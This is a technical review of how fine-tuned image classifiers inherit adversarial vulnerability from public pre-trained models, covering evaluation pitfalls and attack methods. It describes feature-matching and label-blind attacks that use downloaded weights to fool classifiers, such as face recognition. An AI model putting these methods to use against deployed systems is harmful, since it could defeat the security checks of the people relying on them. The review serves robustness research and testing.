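# Inherited adversarial vulnerability in fine-tuned image classifiers: evidence across datasets, architectures and training platforms

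## Transfer learning and adversarial examples

Inherited adversarial vulnerability is a weakness that an image classifier gets from the pre-trained model it was built on. Developers usually build a classifier by taking a network already trained on a large collection of photographs and fine-tuning it for their own task. This practice, called transfer learning, requires less data and computing time than training from scratch. It also means that many unrelated classifiers share most of their internals with a model that anyone can download.

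Neural networks are known to be vulnerable to small, deliberate changes in their input. According to the US standards body NIST (2025), two research groups independently found an effective method for computing such changes in 2013. Experiments are needed to determine whether a fine-tuned model fails on the same kind of altered image as the public model it was trained from, and for the same reason.

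### How developers adapt a pre-trained model

A deep image classifier passes an image through a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer before into new numbers. All the layers except the last form a feature extractor, which converts pixels into a list of features. The last one, the classification layer, weighs those features and gives one score per class. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, write the arrangement as

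S(x) = W · T(x) + B

where T(x) is the feature extractor's output for the image x, W and B are the weights and constants of the classification layer, and S(x) is the list of class scores. The highest score decides the prediction.

The early layers of an image classifier are useful for almost any image. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) reports that the first layer tends to learn the same filters across image networks, for edges at various angles and blobs of colour. The last layers are specific to the original classes. A developer can therefore copy every layer except the old classification layer, add a new classification layer with one output per new class, and then choose how many of the copied layers to freeze (leave unchanged during training).

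Linear probing freezes all the pre-trained layers and trains only the new classification layer. Freezing only the early layers lets the later ones adjust to the target data. Full fine-tuning updates every layer and uses the pre-trained weights only as a starting point. The choice affects training time. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (Zhao and Bagchi, 2025), adapting one large network to a collection of object photographs took 0.71 hours with linear probing and 2.26 hours with full fine-tuning.

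Transfer learning is useful because it can produce an accurate classifier from few training images. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise 65 people from 10 images of each. Starting from VGG-Face, a public face-recognition network, they reached 93.47% accuracy. The same architecture with random starting weights did about as well as guessing, or roughly 1.5% for 65 people.

They then compared the adaptation methods on four tasks, using larger training sets. For the middle column, they tried every possible number of frozen layers and kept the best result.

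| Target task | Pre-trained model | Linear probing | Early layers frozen | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 65 people | VGG-Face | 98.55% | 98.00% (14 of 16 layers) | 75.85% |
| Irises, 1,000 people | VGG16, trained on ImageNet photographs | 88.27% | 88.22% (14 of 16) | 81.72% |
| Traffic signs, 43 types | VGG16, trained on ImageNet photographs | 62.51% | 96.16% (10 of 16) | 94.39% |
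| Flowers, 102 types | ResNet50, trained on ImageNet photographs | 43.63% | 92.45% (10 of 50) | 95.59% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to similarity, arguing that developers can freeze more layers when the new task is closer to the old one. This explanation fits faces, signs and flowers but not irises, which look nothing like ImageNet's everyday photographs and still did best with linear probing. Scarce data is a likelier reason for the iris result, since the set had only 16 training images per person and a network with many adjustable weights tends to memorise a small training set. In the face task, when the researchers cut the training set from 90 images per person to 50 and froze 13 layers instead of 15, accuracy fell to 19.1%, while linear probing still gave 97.69%. Developers with little data may therefore have no practical alternative to freezing nearly every layer.

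### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a model misclassifies it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the definition in a form that a tester can check. Take an image x that the model correctly assigns to class c. Another image z is an adversarial example if the model assigns z to some other class, if z is a valid image, and if

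d(x, z) ≤ ε

where d is a stated distance between images and ε is the perturbation budget. Robust accuracy is then the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. It falls as the budget grows, so the number has no meaning until the distance and ε stand beside it.

The most common distance, L-infinity, is the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 8/255 lets every colour value in the image change by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Croce and Hein mostly used 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny images in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet. The same 8/255 appears as 8 in some papers and as 0.031 in others.

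L2 is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, calculated as the square root of the summed squares of all the changes to pixel values. Within a given L2 limit, an attacker can make a large change to a few pixels or a faint change to many. Croce and Hein used L2 limits of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The same change to every value gives a larger L2 distance in a larger image, so a change of 8/255 gives about 1.7 in a 32 × 32 colour image and about 12 in a 224 × 224 one.

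Neither distance tracks human vision well. DSSIM (structural dissimilarity) tries to. It starts from a similarity score, SSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images, and converts it:

DSSIM = (1 − SSIM) / 2

A DSSIM of 0 means that the images are identical. Wang and colleagues preferred DSSIM to L2 because L2 treats every pixel alike. When they matched the two distances for attack success, the L2 attack left visible, tattoo-like patterns on faces. They set a DSSIM budget of 0.003 for faces, which corresponded to an L2 distance of 8.17. For flowers, the same budget corresponded to an L2 distance of 13.52, so a given DSSIM value does not correspond to a fixed L2 distance. They chose these thresholds by inspecting the images themselves, so "imperceptible" reflects the researchers' judgement and was not measured on viewers.

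Attacks differ in aim as well as size. A targeted attack has to make the classifier output one particular wrong class, for instance by getting one employee's face accepted as another's. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong class will do.

### How small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear classifier to explain why a change of a few grey levels can change a classifier's prediction. A toy version of the example can be worked out by hand.

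Take a 4 × 4 image of 16 grey pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Eight weights are +1 and eight are −1. A positive total means "seven" and a negative total means "three". Suppose that twelve of the pixels are plain mid-grey, 0.5, half of them under positive weights and half under negative ones, so that they cancel. The remaining four have weights +1, −1, +1, −1 and values 0.6, 0.4, 0.7, 0.5. The score is

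0.6 − 0.4 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.4

and the classifier answers "seven".

An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, about 0.031, darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.031, but the 16 changes together lower it by 0.50, to −0.10, and the classification changes to "three". Changing only the four informative pixels would have left the score positive, at 0.27, so the attack also needs the twelve grey pixels, which contributed nothing to the original decision.

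Random noise of the same size is almost harmless because its ups and downs mostly cancel. If each pixel moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the answer flips only if at least 15 of the 16 pixels move the wrong way, which has a 17 in 65,536 chance of happening.

The largest shift that an L-infinity budget ε can cause in a linear score is ε · m · n, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average absolute value of the weights. For a fixed ε and m, the shift grows with n, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. This makes a linear classifier more vulnerable as n grows, provided that its scores on clean images do not grow just as fast. The condition held for a linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues tested on handwritten 3s and 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on attacked ones, although the budget was a generous 0.25.

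For a deep network there is no single list of weights to read off, so the attacker computes the gradient instead: for each pixel, how fast the model's loss (its training measure of error) rises as that pixel changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of full size in the direction that raises the loss:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the model's weights, y is the correct label, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. On the toy classifier, this formula gives exactly the step worked out above. On a deep network it is an approximation, since it treats the network as linear near x. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that networks bend more along the FGSM direction than along random ones. Many small pixel changes can still add up to a large change in the output, but it seems doubtful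 that linearity fully explains adversarial examples in deep networks.

### From one step to a standard test

If the network bends, one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any image outside the budget back to its edge. For L-infinity, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses were nearly equal. They took this as evidence that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Papers often put the number of steps in the name, so PGD-7 is a seven-step attack.

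The same paper set out the usual form of adversarial training, in which an inner step searches for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, and an outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. NIST lists adversarial training among the few defences that have proved resilient, though it makes training longer and usually reduces accuracy on clean images.

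PGD was less reliable than the restarts suggested. Croce and Hein traced part of the problem to cross-entropy, the usual loss. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the class scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any prediction. On one CIFAR-10 model, an improved version of PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 79.67%, barely below the clean accuracy of 81.30%. A set of different attacks lowered it to 40.22%, which showed that the model had looked robust because the first attack had failed.

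That battery is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled so that nobody would have to tune an attack by hand. It has four parts:

- PGD with an automatic step size, on cross-entropy loss;
- the same method on a loss that does not change when someone rescales the scores, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class;
- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients at all.

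AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published defence models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for 8 of those 13.

AutoAttack has since become a common way to measure robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, used it to score more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still uses it. Croce and Hein call it a minimal test. A stronger attack can always lower the measured robust accuracy, so that figure is an upper limit on the true one.

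### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD use gradients, which can only be computed with the model's weights. Attacks that assume such knowledge are called white-box attacks. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines white-box access as complete access to the model, including its architecture and parameters, while NIST's definition also includes the training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send images to the model and see its output, either the scores for all classes or only the winning label. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. For instance, the attacker may know the feature extractor but not the rest of the model.

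Transfer learning makes the grey-box case common. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker has every weight of the pre-trained model and knows which layers the developer froze, but has neither the weights nor the training data of the fine-tuned model. They describe this as white-box access to the pre-trained model and black-box access to the fine-tuned one. However, if a 16-layer network is adapted by linear probing, the attacker knows 15 of the fine-tuned model's 16 layers exactly. After full fine-tuning, the attacker has only an outdated copy of each layer.

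### Three meanings of "transfer"

The literature uses "transfer" in three senses. In transfer learning, it means that features learned on the source task are useful for the target task. The evidence for this is clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images), as in the face example.

Attack transferability is the tendency of adversarial examples made on one model to fool another, even if the two share no weights. Transfer can be stronger in one direction than the other. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary digit classifier with an adversarially trained one. Examples made on the ordinary model caused a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained model, while examples made on the adversarially trained model caused a 40.9% error rate on the ordinary one. A fine-tuned model can also reuse a pre-trained model's features without being vulnerable to all the same attacks. Wang and colleagues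 found that standard attacks on a pre-trained model's own classes almost never fooled the fine-tuned model, but feature-space attacks, which alter the network's internal representation of an image, often did when most layers were frozen.

Robustness can also transfer, but does not always. In what Zhao and Bagchi call robust transfer learning, a developer fine-tunes an adversarially trained model, hoping to keep its resistance to adversarial examples on the new task. Confirming this requires measuring the fine-tuned model's robust accuracy on the target dataset, because neither its clean accuracy nor the pre-trained model's robustness score shows whether the resistance carried over.

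## Stating the claim and setting up a fair test

The claim that a fine-tuned classifier has inherited a vulnerability may mean one of three things. Each needs its own control, a second model or attack that differs only in the factor being tested.

| Claim | Control | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned model is less robust than a model trained from scratch | The same architecture, trained on the target dataset from random weights | Under the same attack, the fine-tuned model does worse than the control |
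| The public weights help an attacker | Adversarial examples made on an unrelated model | Examples made on the public model fool the fine-tuned model more often |
| A flaw planted in the pre-trained weights survives fine-tuning | A clean copy of the weights, fine-tuned in the same way | The flaw appears only in the model built on the tampered weights |

Undefended networks are easy to attack however they were trained, so a fine-tuned model's low robust accuracy alone is not evidence that it inherited its vulnerability. A fair test compares it with a model trained from scratch. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on several image datasets, starting once from random weights and once from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, and then attacked both versions.

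The claim about public weights needs a different comparison, between attacks made on the public model and attacks made on an unrelated one. Some adversarial examples transfer even between models that share no weights, so only the public model's excess success over the unrelated model counts as evidence. The unrelated model should have the same architecture and similar accuracy, or it may just be a worse source of attacks. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, trained 352 models from 21 families of pre-trained networks and attacked each one through stand-in models built on the same pre-trained network. They compared the results with white-box attacks and with black-box attacks that query the target. Their study shows how much damage an attacker with the public weights can do, but it does not separate the effect of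 shared weights from ordinary transferability, because every stand-in shared its target's pre-trained network.

Testing for a planted flaw, such as a hidden trigger, requires comparison with a clean copy of the model, because ordinary networks also misclassify some odd patterns. Researchers who plant the flaw themselves have a clean copy, but someone who downloads a suspect model usually does not.

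White-box robustness and vulnerability in practice need separate evidence. A fine-tuned model could withstand white-box attacks better than a control trained from scratch and still be easier to attack in practice, because an attacker can download the pretrained weights the model started from but has nothing comparable for the control.

### Attack strength

A weak attack can create an apparent difference in robustness between two models or hide a real one. Zhang and colleagues mainly used ten-step PGD. On Pets, a set of cat and dog photographs sorted by breed, it left the from-scratch control with 40.23% accuracy and the fine-tuned model with 15.70%. A stronger attack at the same budget, labelled AA and presumably AutoAttack, reduced these to 5.61% and 1.04%. The fine-tuned model was still less accurate on Pets, but on a flower dataset the stronger attack reversed the order. On Pets, PGD had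 overstated robust accuracy by at least 34.6 percentage points for the control and at least 14.7 for the fine-tuned model.

There was a small warning sign in the simpler attacks. Single-step FGSM left the from-scratch model at 38.18%, slightly below the result for ten-step PGD. An attack with more steps should do at least as well. This is one of the checks that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend for finding a weak or faulty attack:

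- An iterative attack should lower accuracy further than a single-step one.
- A white-box attack should do better than random noise or a black-box attack with the same budget.
- A larger budget should never raise accuracy.
- Doubling the number of steps should make almost no difference. If accuracy keeps falling, the attack has not finished.
- At a very large budget, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing.

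Carlini and colleagues warn that a bad evaluation can pass every check on their list, but the checks do catch real failures. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for marks on paper ballots, accuracy was still 16% under one iterative attack with a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the entire image. The researchers attributed this to gradient masking, in which a model's gradients give the attack no useful direction even though adversarial examples exist. Attacks that do not use gradients can expose masking, and Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least one.

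The attack software also affects the measured result. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) scored attacks by how close each came to the best result from any tested attack across a range of budgets. On CIFAR-10, the improved PGD used in AutoAttack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. The researchers attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A tester who attacks one model with the first library and its control with the second could mistake the difference between libraries for inherited vulnerability.

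AutoAttack remains a reasonable default for L-infinity budgets. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used a similar score on 13 defended models that they had not used to design their attacks. AutoAttack scored at least 98% on all of them under L-infinity but as low as 93.7% under L2, so a tester using L2 should add other attacks.

### Perturbation budget

A perturbation budget is ambiguous without a pixel scale. Zhang and colleagues give theirs as 0.5 and also use 2.0, which exceeds the range of pixel values on a 0-to-1 scale. They most likely mean 0.5 out of 255, one-sixteenth of the common 8/255 budget, so their main result would concern extremely small changes.

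Small budgets are useful when neither model has a defence. When Zhang and colleagues raised the budget to 2.0, ten-step PGD reduced the accuracy of the from-scratch Pets model to 5.45% and that of the fine-tuned one to 0%. At 8/255 both would probably be at or near zero, so a tester would see no difference.

A single budget can also give a misleading ranking. Scionis and colleagues compared 20 CIFAR-10 models under L2 and found that 17 of them changed rank by at least five places when the budget differed from the usual reference value. They recommend plotting robust accuracy against the budget. A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve in one run. It searches for the smallest change that fools the model on each image, and the robust accuracy at any budget is the share of images that need a change larger than that budget.

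### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one the tester designs around the particular model and its defences. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), such attacks have bypassed more than 50 defences published at leading machine-learning venues. Surviving an attack with default settings is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

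Although an ordinary fine-tuned model has no defence, the attack should run through its whole processing pipeline. Suppose a developer enlarges 32 × 32 images to 224 × 224 to suit an ImageNet model. An attacker who alters the enlarged image can change 49 times as many pixel values as one who alters the original. If the from-scratch control takes the small images directly, the two attacks are unequal even at the same ε. The tester should apply the budget to the original image for both models.

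A test of whether public weights help an attacker has to use attacks that exploit those weights properly. Wang and colleagues showed that this requires feature-space attacks. A tester who tried only standard attacks on the pre-trained model's own classes could wrongly conclude that the weights don't help.

### Repeated runs

Training and attacks both involve chance. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a small study of clothing images, Durgule (2026) trained with three random seeds and ran PGD from three random starting points per image. An image counted as robust only if all three attacks failed. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten starting points have worked well in earlier research.

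Repeating the fine-tuning does not vary the pre-trained weights, because every run starts from the same download. Ten such runs give a reliable result for one pre-trained model, but a claim about ImageNet pre-training in general needs several models that were pre-trained independently.

The number of test images also limits precision. Scionis and colleagues used 1,000 images, which gives a robust accuracy near 50% a margin of error of about 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. Attacking both models on the same images makes the comparison more precise.

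### The decline ratio and its rivals

Fine-tuned models usually start with higher clean accuracy than their from-scratch controls, so they have more to lose. Zhang and colleagues therefore report the decline ratio, the fraction of clean accuracy that an attack removes:

decline ratio = (clean accuracy − robust accuracy) / clean accuracy

For the Pets models under ten-step PGD, the calculation is:

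- Fine-tuned: (89.78 − 15.70) / 89.78 = 82.5%
- From scratch: (60.62 − 40.23) / 60.62 = 33.6%

Fine-tuning added 29 points of clean accuracy, but the attack removed more than four-fifths of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, compared with one-third of the control's. The stronger AA attack removed 98.8% and 90.7%, respectively, so the fine-tuned model still does worse, but by a much smaller margin.

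A third measure, attack success rate, has at least two definitions. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification* (2023) counts only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. The resulting rate equals the decline ratio if the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one. Arakelyan and colleagues count every image that the model gets wrong after the attack, including those it already got wrong, so their rate equals 100% minus robust accuracy.

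These measures can rank two models differently. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a Pets model with adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was poor:

| Pets model, ten-step PGD | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Decline ratio | Wrong after attack, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 60.62% | 40.23% | 33.6% | 59.8% |
| Fine-tuned normally | 89.78% | 15.70% | 82.5% | 84.3% |
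| Fine-tuned with adversarial training | 40.28% | 31.56% | 21.6% | 68.4% |

The adversarially trained model is the most robust of the three when measured by decline ratio, but the from-scratch model's robust accuracy is almost 9 points higher. Which of the two does better on attack success depends on how it is defined.

The decline ratio is a poor guide when clean accuracy is low. A classifier that gives the same answer for every image has a decline ratio of zero, because no attack can change its output. Robust accuracy alone can make a fine-tuned model look acceptable merely because its clean accuracy was high. Publishing clean and robust accuracy together avoids both problems and lets readers calculate measures such as the decline ratio.

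The decline ratio also covers different images for each model, since each model classifies different images correctly. The extra images that a fine-tuned model gets right may be difficult ones that it classifies correctly by only a small margin, and those would be the easiest to attack. A tester can check for this by comparing the models only on images that both classify correctly.

### Changing one factor at a time

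The starting weights should be the only planned difference between a fine-tuned model and its from-scratch control. Both models need the same architecture, target images, data augmentation and input size. Their learning rates can differ, because a rate that suits fine-tuning may leave the control badly trained. Zhang and colleagues tried several combinations of learning rates and reported the best accuracy for each type of model.

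Clean accuracy is harder to hold constant, because raising it is the purpose of pre-training. A tester can get around this by choosing a dataset large enough for the from-scratch model to catch up. On CIFAR-10, both of Zhang and colleagues' models reached about 95%, and the fine-tuned one was still far less robust. Other comparisons also need to change one thing at a time. If a tester switches to a training platform that supplies different pre-trained weights, they cannot tell whether the platform or the weights caused the result.

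### A test that cannot settle the question

John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, set out to help researchers choose a robust pre-trained model. They fine-tuned three networks pre-trained on ImageNet (ResNet50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2) on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers). They then attacked the fine-tuned models with random noise, FGSM and PGD.

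The study has no control models trained from scratch, so it cannot show whether fine-tuning made any of the models less robust. It also does not test whether public weights help an attacker, because the attacks used the fine-tuned models' own gradients. It could still have ranked the three networks by robustness, but John and Behmanush report only the lowest and highest accuracy across perturbation budgets from 0.001 to 0.5. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 under PGD, these are 23.20% and 49.39%, and readers cannot work out the accuracy at 8/255 (about 0.031) from them.

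ResNet50's lowest robust accuracy, 23.20%, is suspiciously high. If pixels run from 0 to 1, every value lies within 0.5 of mid-grey, so an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square. The classifier must then give every image the same label, which is right for only 10% of them because CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size. Robust accuracy at this budget therefore cannot exceed 10%, which means that PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 13% of the images. The other two networks also stayed above 10%.

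A different pixel scale would not explain the result. Image pipelines often subtract an average from each pixel and divide by the standard deviation. A perturbation budget of 0.5 applied after that step would be roughly 0.11 on the original scale, still more than three times 8/255. Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuned CIFAR-10 model kept only 1.34% accuracy at a far smaller budget.

The lowest accuracies under each attack show further problems:

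| Fine-tuned model | Random noise | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 17.24% | 17.74% | 17.60% |
| ResNet50, MNIST | 7.31% | 36.94% | 31.89% |
| MobileNet-V2, MNIST | 90.13% | 10.22% | 69.62% |

If the attack works, the figures should fall from left to right. Instead, random noise did as much damage as PGD to DenseNet-121 and far more to ResNet50, and single-step FGSM did much more damage than PGD to MobileNet-V2. For DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the noise and FGSM results are identical to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

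ResNet50's accuracy on noisy images suggests a fault outside the attacks. The model classified 92.44% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but never more than 51.15% of those with random noise. The smallest noise budget, 0.001, is about a quarter of one step between pixel values in an ordinary image file, so it should have almost no effect. The clean and attacked images may have gone through different preprocessing. Running the attack code with a budget of zero would check this, since it should reproduce the clean accuracy exactly.

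## Attacks computed from the public pre-trained model

Anyone can download an exact copy of a fine-tuned model's frozen layers, so an attacker can compute those layers' output for any image without querying the model. The later layers are secret, but their only input is that output, so an attacker who controls it can in principle control the prediction. Wang and colleagues built a working attack based on this idea in 2018.

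### Matching another image's features

The attacker starts with two pictures: a source image x_s, which the classifier should get wrong, and a target image x_t from the class it should output instead. Let T_K(x) be the output of layer K of the pre-trained model. The attacker searches for an altered image x′ that solves

minimise ‖T_K(x′) − T_K(x_t)‖ subject to d(x′, x_s) < P

The attack minimises the Euclidean distance between the features of x′ and those of the target image. The distance d between images is DSSIM, and P is the perturbation budget. The objective does not use the fine-tuned model's classes, weights or training data. In a face-recognition system, x′ would still look like the attacker's photograph to a person, but its features would be close to those of an employee's photograph.

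The fine-tuned model computes S(x) = g(T_K(x)), where g is all the layers after K. If the match is perfect, so that T_K(x′) = T_K(x_t), then S(x′) = S(x_t) for any g. The model therefore gives both images the same label, however long the developer trained g on private data. Networks such as ResNet50 have shortcuts that carry data past some layers, but the argument still holds if K is the last layer of a block, because each block takes its input only from the block before.

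Wang and colleagues ran an optimiser for 2,000 steps on each pair of images, with a penalty whenever x′ exceeded the budget. Each pair took about two minutes on one graphics card. *Risks of Transferring Knowledge from Deep Models*, a poster on the same attack by Wang, Yao and colleagues, reports that most of the changes to faces fell in the hair and along the edges of the face, where they are hard to notice.

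### When the match is only approximate

A small budget rarely allows a perfect match, so it matters how close is close enough. Let the features of x′ and x_t differ by at most η. Suppose also that each class score is L-Lipschitz in the features, which means that a score changes by at most L times the distance that the features move. One class's score can then fall by up to Lη while another's rises by up to Lη. The margin between two classes (the difference between their scores) therefore moves by at most

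2Lη

If the target image's class scores higher than every other class by more than this amount, the classifier must give x′ the same label as the target image. Under linear probing, only one layer follows the features, and L is the largest norm of any row in that layer's weight matrix.

If L = 1, η = 0.2 and the margin is 1, the margin can shrink by at most 2 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.4. At least 0.6 remains, so the attack is certain to succeed.

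Fine-tuning weakens this guarantee. The attacker matched the features in the public model, but the developer's version of layer K has since changed. Let d₁ be the distance by which fine-tuning moved the features of x′, and d₂ the distance by which it moved those of x_t. In the fine-tuned model the two images can be up to η + d₁ + d₂ apart, and the bound becomes

2L(η + d₁ + d₂)

With d₁ = d₂ = 0.2, this gives 2 × 1 × 0.6 = 1.2, which is more than the margin of 1, so the altered image may get a different label. In this example, the guarantee no longer holds once the combined drift reaches 0.3.

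The attack may still work without the guarantee. The bound assumes that fine-tuning pushes the two images' features apart in the worst direction. If fine-tuning instead moves both sets of features by 0.2 in the same direction, features that were 0.2 apart stay 0.2 apart, and the attack works as well as before. An attacker can measure only η, but a tester who has both models can also measure the drift by passing the same images through each and comparing the features.

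### Results on four tasks

Wang and colleagues attacked the most accurate fine-tuned model for each of their four tasks. For the targeted attack, they drew 1,000 random pairs of source and target images and counted a success only when the model gave the altered source image the target's label. For the untargeted attack, they gave each of 1,000 source images five possible targets from different classes, used the one whose features they could match most closely, and counted any wrong label as a success.

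| Task | Pre-trained model | Training method | Budget (DSSIM) | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | VGG-Face | Linear probing | 0.003 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | VGG16 | Linear probing | 0.005 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | VGG16 | 10 of 16 layers frozen | 0.01 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | ResNet50 | Full fine-tuning | 0.003 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

Elsewhere the paper gives the traffic-sign budget as 0.005, with the same success rates.

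Targeted attacks had a high success rate when the developer had frozen every copied layer, but on the fully fine-tuned flower model they succeeded about as often as picking one of the 102 labels at random would. The dataset, pre-trained model, budget and number of frozen layers all vary together, so the table alone cannot show which of them made the difference. A smaller budget cannot be the reason flowers were harder to attack than faces, because the DSSIM budget was the same for both and the L2 budget was larger for flowers.

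The untargeted results are harder to interpret because random noise also causes errors. The iris model was especially fragile. Deleting 2% of the pixels at random cut its accuracy from 88.27% to 51.93%, so its 100% untargeted failure rate is weak evidence that the public weights helped the attack. The 95.9% targeted success rate is much stronger evidence, because noise would rarely produce one chosen label out of 1,000.

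### Results layer by layer

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of depth more directly in a second experiment. They attacked each layer of the pre-trained model in turn, keeping the fine-tuned model, dataset and budget fixed.

For faces, where the developer froze all 15 copied layers, the success rate of targeted attacks was highest at layer 15 and stayed above 88.4% down to layer 13, but dropped to 1.2% by layer 10. The pattern was the same for irises, where the success rate fell below 40% at layer 10. Wang and colleagues explain that early layers represent lines and edges, which an attacker cannot imitate without changing the picture a lot. In the bound, this means η stays large. L is probably larger too, because any mismatch passes through more layers before it reaches the scores.

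On traffic signs, the attack succeeded most often at layer 10, the last layer frozen during fine-tuning, and less often at earlier or later layers. Features in the earlier layers were harder to match, and fine-tuning had changed how the developer's model computed features in the later ones. On flowers, where fine-tuning had changed every layer, success was low whichever layer the researchers attacked.

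These runs varied the layer that the attacker chose. Varying the number of layers that the developer froze would be a more direct test. Still, the runs suggest that an attacker who doesn't know how many layers are frozen could start with the deepest copied layer and work backwards, using a few queries to see where success peaks. Wang and colleagues also found a way to use a few queries to identify the pre-trained model behind a linear probe.

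### Why attacks on the original classes failed

Wang and colleagues ran a standard white-box attack, by Carlini and Wagner, on the public model and sent the resulting adversarial examples to the fine-tuned one. On all four tasks, fewer than 0.3% of the examples fooled the fine-tuned model.

Their explanation is that the two models have different classification layers and so draw their boundaries in different places. Suppose a network has only two features. The original classifier separates cats from dogs by whether feature 1 is positive, while the fine-tuned one separates two kinds of flower by whether feature 2 is positive. For an image with features (0.1, 0.8), a standard attack needs to move feature 1 only slightly below zero to change the cat-or-dog label. Feature 2 is still 0.8, so the flower label stays the same. Matching the features of a target image at (0.5, −0.7) would change the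 flower label, because it also makes feature 2 negative.

*Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* (2020) argues the opposite. It proposes that each score of a fine-tuned model is roughly a weighted sum of the pre-trained model's scores, so an attack on one model should usually mislead the other. The premise is plausible for linear probing, because a ResNet18's 1,000 ImageNet scores will normally determine its 512 features completely. But the conclusion does not follow. In the two-feature example, the attack changes one original score just enough to cross one boundary, and the new classifier may give that score little weight.

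The size of the perturbation probably matters as well. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works, so it stops soon after crossing the nearest boundary. The feature-matching attack used a fixed perturbation budget and made the iris model misclassify almost every image, even when aimed at the wrong layer. If standard attacks fooled the same model less than 0.3% of the time, their perturbations must have been much smaller. The result shows that minimal attacks on the original classes do not transfer, but larger ones might.

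### Attacking without knowing the classes

Feature matching still requires a picture from the attacker's target class. Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020) asked in *Headless Horseman* how much damage an attacker could do with less. The title refers to a classifier whose "head", or classification layer, the attacker cannot see.

The first experiment tested whether an attack needs a classification layer. Each CIFAR-10 class was represented by a centroid, the average of its images' features. The attack moved an image's features away from its own class's centroid and towards the others. At a budget of 8/255, this reduced a separately trained ResNet18's accuracy to 10.57%, compared with 11.01% for PGD on the stand-in model's complete network, including its classification layer. At 4/255 the figures were 37.64% and 35.24%, so the classification layer made little difference. However, because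 the networks were trained separately, this experiment measured ordinary attack transferability, not inherited vulnerability.

Their label-blind attack does rely on shared weights. The attacker knows neither the fine-tuned model's classes nor its training data, and does not even know how many classes it has. The steps are:

1. Pass the clean image through the public ImageNet model and rank the 1,000 ImageNet classes by score.
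2. Choose a class near the top of the ranking, other than the winner.
3. Run PGD to make the public model output that class, using the whole budget of 8/255.
4. Give the altered image to the fine-tuned model.

The picture does not have to belong to any ImageNet class, because the attacker uses the ranking only to find a direction in which the features move easily. Classes near the top of the ranking worked better than unlikely ones.

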